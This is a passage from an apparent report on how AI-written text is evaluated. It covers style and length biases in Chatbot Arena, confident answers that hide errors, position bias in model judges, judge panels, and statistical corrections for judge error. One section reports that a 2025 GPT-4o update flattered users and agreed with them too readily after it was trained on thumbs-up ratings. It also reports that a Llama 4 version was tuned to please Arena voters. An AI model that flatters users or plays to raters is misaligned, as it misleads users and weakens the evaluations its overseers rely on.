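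The effect of style also differs between tasks. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it did not correct the search ranking for style while it investigated. A length effect estimated mostly from everyday chat could therefore be wrong for a historical overview or a research report. Randomised trials, which Li and colleagues hoped to run, would be more reliable. They could show voters the same answer with added padding or with added facts.

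### Confidence and factual errors

Voters may also respond to an answer's tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts contained a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and another, told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, marked errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

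| Instruction about tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only about 50 or 60 answers of each kind, so the authoritative answers may not really have contained more errors than the others. But the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in the authoritative answers.

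The authoritative answers also received slightly higher ratings for quality, and the cautious ones received the lowest. Refusals, as well as confidence, may explain the difference. The cautious instruction made models refuse 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally, and refusals lowered ratings more than any other fault and much more than factual errors did.

These results show that people often fail to notice errors, especially in confident answers, not that they knowingly prefer a confident falsehood to a cautious truth. The models date from 2023 and the raters weren't Arena visitors, but visitors are probably no more careful than these raters, since nobody pays them or asks them to check facts.

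Style control can't fully solve this problem. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to Arena's formula, and a measure of confidence could be added in the same way. That would remove the average advantage of sounding confident, but it wouldn't reveal which answers contained errors, because votes by people who missed the errors carry no information about them.

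### Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena. The version released for download was different. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder (2025) reports that its answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

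heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that customised versions weren't expressly forbidden and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. The version Meta released ranked about 32nd when Arena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the released version wasn't tuned for Arena.

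The episode shows that a developer can raise a model many places in the ranking by tuning it for Arena's voters. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from length, formatting or emoticons, since the two versions may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show that the voters were wrong to like the experimental version. The ranking misled readers mainly because they couldn't use the version that was ranked.

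A similar problem affected ChatGPT's users later the same month. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it began flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

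Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased someone at the time, but flattery can do that and still make a model less reliable. A trial that measured immediate approval was therefore unlikely to catch the fault.

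### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues argue that Arena's rules also gave large companies an unfair advantage. They analysed about 2 million contests involving 243 models and found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Publishing only the best of several scores exaggerates a model's strength. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With the same margin, the best of 27 identical copies would typically score about 20 points too high.

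The private versions weren't identical, though, so a company could also pick one that voters actually preferred. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap may be partly luck and partly a real difference in appeal. If a company releases the version that scored best, its users benefit from any real difference, but the score is still misleading to the extent that it was lucky.

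The paper's second complaint is that companies whose models appear more often see more of the visitors' prompts. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited, so the model had apparently learned to do well on Arena's kind of prompt rather than to write better in general.

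Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show a Cohere model less often than its rivals. This gives them an interest in the result, but other researchers can check most of their evidence against public records.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and planned improvements, but rejected part of their analysis as unsupported by evidence. It confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, because this improves the site for visitors. That aim is reasonable, but the practice also gives the most data to the companies with the best models.

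Arena has since changed some of its methods. In July 2025, it announced an improved method for giving less weight to contests between models that appear often, so that frequent appearances would not distort the scores. Since September 2025, it has marked scores as "preliminary" for models it tested anonymously, until enough people have voted on the public release. New votes gradually correct a lucky score, but they don't remove the advantage of having tried many versions or seen more prompts.

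### Public votes and professional writers

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 425 models on creative writing using about 1.5 million votes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521. On Arena's scale, a four-point lead means winning 50.6% of contests. The model in 15th place, 43 points behind, would still beat the leader 44% of the time. The order of the top models is therefore a poor guide to which one will write the better story for a particular prompt.

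Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* ranks 35 models using more than 5,000 comparisons by selected judges, including screenwriters, poets and copyeditors. The judges did not know which models had written the texts. The prompts cover business and everyday writing as well as fiction. Surge AI argues that Arena's visitors often spend only a few seconds on a vote, which favours confident, polished answers over coherent and original ones. It gives no measurements to support this, and it has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells evaluation by human experts.

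The Hemingway-bench ranking is somewhat older than Arena's and includes none of Arena's top five models. The table compares the positions of ten models that appear in both rankings, some of which ran with different settings in each.

| Model | Arena, creative writing (of 425) | Hemingway-bench (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 8 |
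| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96 | 32 |
| Qwen3 Max | 126 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 145 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 237 | 34 |

For these ten models, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.85. If quick votes regularly put impressive nonsense ahead of good prose, the rankings should differ more. But much of the agreement comes from the wide gap between the strongest and weakest models. Among the first six in the table, the correlation is only 0.54, though six models are too few for a reliable figure.

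The clearest disagreement is over Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. Arena ranks Claude two places above Gemini, while Surge's writers put Gemini ahead by 38 points, more than the margins of error can explain. Professional writers may value something in Gemini's prose that the public overlooks. Gemini may also be better at emails and business documents, which Arena's creative-writing ranking leaves out.

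## Methods for reducing judge bias, tested on long documents

Length and style controls adjust for features of a text that a program can count. Other remedies change what the judge reads, how many judges vote, or how researchers average the verdicts. Most tests of model judges use answers of a few hundred words, so they provide little evidence about judging a research report. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested two common remedies, rubrics and references, on documents averaging about 9,250 tokens.

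### Rubrics and references on long documents

The LongJudgeBench benchmark combines six collections with expert verdicts. Two contain research reports, and the others contain surveys of computer science, medical reviews, creative writing and long chains of reasoning that end in an answer. Eight judges (counting Qwen3-32B twice, with and without its reasoning mode) assessed the documents with no help, with a rubric, with a reference, or with both. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge put in the same order as the experts or, for the reasoning task, the share of answers that it correctly marked right or wrong.

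The creative-writing pairs have no references, so the table leaves them out.

| | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Average of all eight judges | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Average without the reasoning task | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

References helped more than rubrics overall because of the reasoning task, where they raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.82. The reference in that task is the correct answer, so the judge only has to compare two answers. On the other tasks, rubrics did slightly better than references, and neither added much more than three points.

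Rubrics helped most on one collection of research reports, raising average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.71. The experts who scored those reports agreed with each other only 68% of the time, so there may have been little room for more improvement. On the medical reviews, rubrics lowered accuracy from 0.52 to 0.48. On the creative writing from WritingPreferenceBench, they had almost no effect (0.577 without a rubric and 0.578 with one). Even when a rubric lists originality and emotional effect as criteria, the judge still has to recognise them in the text.

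Judges given both a rubric and a reference were often less accurate than judges given only one. Qwen3-Max's accuracy on the structure of surveys was 0.82 with a reference alone and 0.50 with both. Each of those prompts contains four surveys, which total about 115,000 tokens before the rubric and reference are added. Some long prompts in the benchmark exceeded a judge's input limit, and Chen and colleagues counted the missing verdicts as errors. This may explain part of the fall, but a very long prompt could also make a judge less accurate even within the limit. Reasoning before answering didn't help either. Averaged over the four settings, Qwen3-32B scored 0.51 with its reasoning mode and 0.57 without it.

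### Ties and the failure analysis

Ties make some of these accuracies misleadingly low. Suppose experts give three reports 8.2, 7.9 and 7.1, and a judge gives them 8, 8 and 7. The judge never reverses the experts' order, but its tie on the first pair counts as an error, so its accuracy is 0.67. Judges that give round numbers lose accuracy this way, and one that gave every report the same score would get close to zero. Chen and colleagues' random-guessing baseline of 0.5 therefore applies only to judges that never tie.

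The rank correlations help distinguish ties from reversals. With both a rubric and a reference, GPT-5.2's accuracy on survey structure was 0.15, but its Spearman correlation with the experts was −0.04. A judge with no ties and a correlation near zero would get roughly half the pairs right, so many of GPT-5.2's errors must be ties or missing verdicts. GPT-4o-mini, when given a reference, had a similar accuracy on survey content (0.17) but a correlation of −0.57, which means it tended to rank the surveys backwards.

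The failure analysis describes two reports that Qwen3-Max overrated. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered software syntax and general background, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. The other user asked about Streamable HTTP, a recently released technology, and the report described a different kind of streaming with a similar name. Qwen3-Max gave that report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37.

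Both reports were long and organised but mostly didn't answer the question. They show how a judge can go wrong, but two examples can't show how often this happens. The judge may also score most reports higher than people do, so the gaps of more than three points don't mean that it ranked these two wrongly. Comparing its scores for these reports with its scores for shorter ones that answered the question would be a useful check.

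### Why references helped more in RAVEL

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, found a much larger benefit from references. They tested models on filling a gap in a text, expanding an outline, revising a draft and writing from an instruction alone. People with backgrounds in writing scored the results. The researchers then removed parts of the judge's prompt. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the judge still ranked two texts in the same order as people had.

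| Judge's prompt | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing from an instruction | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88 | 88 | 90 | 92 | – |
| Without the rubric | 76 | 78 | 74 | 72 | 14.5 |
| Without the list of qualities to assess | 78 | 82 | 78 | 76 | 11.0 |
| Without the reference | 72 | 64 | 64 | 56 | 25.5 |

The paper's text gives the benefit of the rubric and the list of qualities as 11 to 13.5 points, but the figures in its table average 14.5 and 11. Every percentage is even, which would be consistent with 50 pairs per task. If so, a ten-point difference is only five pairs.

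Feng and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their judge, the same model that gained only three points from references in LongJudgeBench. One likely reason for the difference is that they wrote most of the instructions by working backwards from the references, so each reference matches its instruction unusually closely. Another is that the people scoring the gap-filling task also saw the reference, and their guidelines told them to treat it as worth four points out of five. Giving the judge the same standard would bring its scores closer to theirs, but wouldn't necessarily make it agree better with readers who had never seen the reference.

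The largest loss, 36 points for writing from an instruction, is also the hardest to interpret. The judge's prompt for that task, as printed in the paper, doesn't mention a reference, so it's unclear what the researchers removed.

### Judging both orders

Model judges often favour the text in a certain position. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured this with summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, after making the summaries nearly equal in length. Four judges compared each pair twice, in opposite orders. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs, which means they picked a different summary each time.

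The judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times for 52% of pairs and the second both times for 1%. When the article came last, it chose the second both times for 26% and the first both times for 7%.

The bias is also stronger in some judges than in others. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of news summaries in both orders. It chose whichever summary was shown second both times in 794 cases, and whichever was shown first both times in one case. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

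The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. A system then gains nothing from its position, but pairs on which the verdict changes with the order still provide no information about quality. If the verdict changes on half the pairs and favours system A on 70% of the others, A's average win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 60%, which understates the 70% preference in the consistent verdicts. On LongJudgeBench's creative writing, GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed with the order on 79% of pairs, which helps to explain why its accuracy was only 0.51. Kimi-K2.6's verdict changed on 11%.

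*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most inconsistency often matter least for ranking the systems, because the two texts are close in quality. This is reassuring only when the systems themselves are far apart in quality.

Allowing the judge to call two texts equal, with no other change, increased inconsistency in six of Zarei's eight combinations, because judges often picked a winner in one order and called the pair equal in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called a pair equal, yet its rate of contradiction rose from 53% to 70% with the article first. The option worked better when judges assessed four qualities separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries before deciding. This cut inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with assessing the qualities without the option or the analysis.

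Much of that improvement came from judges calling the summaries equal. They did so in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and consistently picked a winner for only 9% to 29%. When forced to give a single verdict on overall quality, they had consistently picked a winner for 47% to 76% of pairs. A judge that called every pair equal would be perfectly consistent but could never identify the better summary. Zarei and colleagues collected no human verdicts, so it is unclear whether the summaries really were equal.

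### Panels of different models

A panel is meant to cancel biases that belong to one model, such as a preference for its own writing. According to Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the original proposal, by Verga and colleagues in 2024, found that panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large judge. This works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation r, the panel contains about as much information as

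n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, for sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled. On the main set, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

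The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three sets of sentences. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, because Kohli used the human labels to identify the best judge. Someone without labels wouldn't know which judge to choose. On the main set, the panel was 72.0% accurate and the individual judges averaged about 67.5%, so voting was still better than picking a judge at random.

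Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers with known preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on one collection, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a group of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority verdict was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second collection, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

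Adding judges whose errors are more independent helps only if those judges are good enough. Shared errors also affect significance tests. When Hossain and colleagues treated each of ten judges' votes as a separate observation, up to 28% of comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair of answers once.

Neither study used stories or reports, but the limit probably applies to them too, because judges from different companies preferred AI-written literature reviews that experts ranked below human-written ones. A panel of those judges would also have ranked the reviews wrongly.

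### Splitting a verdict into criteria

A judge asked for one overall score can base it on a general impression, such as how smoothly the text reads. Yes-or-no criteria make the judge consider each point separately, and people can check the answers. When models and analysts applied such criteria to finance reports, they usually agreed.

But somebody must choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts. If a list for the lighthouse story has eight items on plot and grammar and two on originality, all weighted equally, a competent story without an original idea could score 80%.

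*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain model judge with a method in which a model proposes three criteria and their weights. Both were tested on simplified sentences, chat answers, product descriptions, code edits and travel plans. In six of ten comparisons, the method with separate criteria had a lower correlation with people's ratings than the plain judge did.

In their own method, a model proposes criteria and rubrics, the program adds suitable existing metrics, and a regression weights each one by how closely its scores follow a small set of human ratings, usually fewer than 100. The resulting scores correlated better with human ratings than the plain judge's did in nine of the ten comparisons, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. With the judge Qwen3-32B, for example, the Kendall correlation for product descriptions rose from 0.27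 to 0.38. The results suggest that how the criteria are chosen and weighted matters more than simply having them. However, poor ratings would produce poor weights, and weights learned from general readers could reward what experts dislike.

The order in which a rubric presents its options can also affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings produced with a fixed order and with a balanced order. Even for the least biased judge, the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases. Balancing the order removed this effect but didn't necessarily bring the scores closer to human scores, because other biases remained.

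### Training and screening human raters

Human raters can be careless or interpret the same criterion differently. Training is meant to give them a common interpretation, and screening removes unreliable raters or verdicts. For the creative-writing pairs in LongJudgeBench, 11 professional evaluators first spent eight hours practising with the scoring guidelines. For one collection of research reports, two annotators scored each document and a third settled large disagreements.

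These precautions are sensible, but it's unclear how much they improved the verdicts, because neither LongJudgeBench nor RAVEL compares trained and untrained raters on the same texts. The experts in SummEval agreed more closely after reviewing their disagreements, but they could also see each other's scores.

Screening can also remove real differences in taste. When researchers drop pairs on which annotators disagree, as they did for the creative-writing test, the remaining verdicts are more reliable but less typical of what readers think. Feng and colleagues asked the five annotators who had agreed most with the others to recheck every annotation intended for release. This would tend to overrule any annotators with unusual but well-founded preferences. A safer screen checks only whether raters read the text, for example by asking about its plot.

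### Correcting for a judge's error rates

Statistical corrections accept that a judge is biased and estimate by how much. They require a sample of texts that both people and the judge have assessed. The sample gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of good texts it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad texts it fails. The correction is then

corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

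If a judge passes 70% of summaries, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, the corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%. As a check, if 60 of 100 summaries are good, the judge passes 54 of them and 16 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 70.

The formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, magnifies any error in the sensitivity and specificity. If the true specificity in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the corrected rate would be 50%. The magnification grows as the denominator shrinks. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad texts equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

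Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In the example, with a random sample of 200 human-labelled summaries, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, however many summaries the judge scores. Reporting only the share of the 200 that people passed would give a margin of about 7 points, so adding the judge's verdicts would make the estimate less precise.

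Even in the most favourable case, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% for this correction to be more precise than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes and found none accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval. The correction is still useful when a researcher has old labels from a similar set of texts and can't obtain new ones.

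Even an accurate judge's results need correction when what it looks for is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If such a judge called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%, because most of those matches would be false positives.

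### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference works with scores as well as pass/fail judgements. It measures the difference between the judge's average and people's average on the human-scored sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on all the texts. If the judge averages 4.2 on 10,000 stories, and its average on a random sample of them is 0.7 higher than people's, the estimated human average for all the stories is 4.2 − 0.7 = 3.5.

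The precision depends on how much the difference between the judge's scores and people's ratings varies from story to story. Suppose the sample has 100 stories and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The average of those ratings alone has a margin of error of about 0.20. If the judge's scores were higher than people's by about 0.7 on average, and that difference had a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin would fall to 0.12. If the judge's scores varied as much as people's but were unrelated to them, the margin would rise to 0.28.

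A refinement called PPI++ limits that risk:

estimate = people's average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all texts − judge's average on the sample)

If human scores average 3.4 on the sample and the judge's scores average 4.1, setting λ to 1 gives 3.4 + (4.2 − 4.1) = 3.5, as before. Setting it to 0 ignores the judge and gives 3.4. The method chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge has little influence.

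Both corrections adjust an average rather than individual judgements, so a developer can use them to report how good a model's stories are overall, but not to decide which of two drafts to keep. They also assume that the people in the sample judge correctly, whether those people are experts or general readers.

### When the sample differs from the texts

Both methods can fail badly when the human-scored sample doesn't resemble the texts under evaluation. Suppose the judge overrates summaries of news by 0.7 and summaries of novels by 1.5. If the sample contains only news summaries and the texts under evaluation are all summaries of novels, prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's average of 4.2 to 3.5, when the right figure is 2.7. A larger sample of news summaries would make the estimate look more precise without bringing it closer to 2.7.

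The error-rate correction still works when the human-scored sample has a different share of good summaries from the full set, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. In the earlier example, 60% of the summaries were good and the judge passed 70%. Suppose the human-scored sample is older and only 50% of it is good. The error-rate correction still gives 60%. Prediction-powered inference gives 55%, because the judge passes 65% of the sample (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4), 15 points more than people do, and the method subtracts those 15 points from the 70%.

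However, a judge's sensitivity and specificity often change from one system's texts to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
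|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models made a wrong estimate worse and still gave an interval that excluded the true value. Sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model avoided false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead.

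Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for every system, with confidence intervals, and drawing a weaker conclusion when either measure is low or differs between systems. These measures could also differ between human and AI writing. If a judge is more generous to AI prose, error rates measured on AI drafts will be wrong for human ones, and a correction based on them could increase the bias it was meant to remove.

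### Can a model replace a human annotator?

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, checks whether a model would be an acceptable substitute for one of the people on a panel. It requires at least three annotators and a modest set of texts that they have all judged.

The test removes one annotator and compares both that person's verdicts and the model's with those of the remaining annotators. For each text, it records whether the annotator or the model is closer to the others, with a tie counting for both. If, out of 100 stories, the model is closer or tied on 78 and the annotator is closer or tied on 80, the model is two percentage points behind.

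Because models cost less than people, the test allows the model to be slightly worse. Researchers set a margin in advance, usually a larger one for experts, whose time is expensive. With a margin of 20 points, the test checks whether the model's true deficit is smaller than 20. Here a two-point deficit on 100 stories is enough to conclude that it is smaller, but the same deficit on 20 stories wouldn't be enough. The test repeats this for every annotator and adjusts for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

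The test is fair in that it makes the same comparison for the model and the annotator. But whether a model passes depends on the margin and on who the annotators are. If readers hardly agree with one another, as was the case for the general readers of literary imitations, no single reader will be very close to the rest and a model can pass easily. The test also compares judgements of individual texts, so a judge could pass and still favour one system consistently enough to reverse a ranking.

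### Predicting the spread of verdicts

A majority verdict or an average score doesn't show how divided the readers were. Two stories could both average 3 out of 5, one because everyone gave it a 3 and the other because half the readers gave it a 1 and half a 5. A judge could estimate the share of readers who would give each answer, instead of producing a single answer. If 70 out of 100 readers preferred story A, a prediction of 70% would be better than a confident verdict for A, even though both favour A.

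Kohli found that shared errors severely limit how well the votes of a panel of models can reproduce human disagreement. All nine models gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 items in the main set, and about 9% of those unanimous answers contradicted the human majority. A judge trained on the full range of readers' verdicts might do better, since it would have examples of texts that divide people.

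Testing such predictions requires many readers for each text. If 70% of all readers would prefer story A, the share in a sample of 100 will usually fall between 61% and 79%, but in a sample of ten it could easily be from 40% to 100%. The short stories that Tutone and colleagues studied had about two ratings each, too few to show whether a story divided its readers or one of them had misread it.
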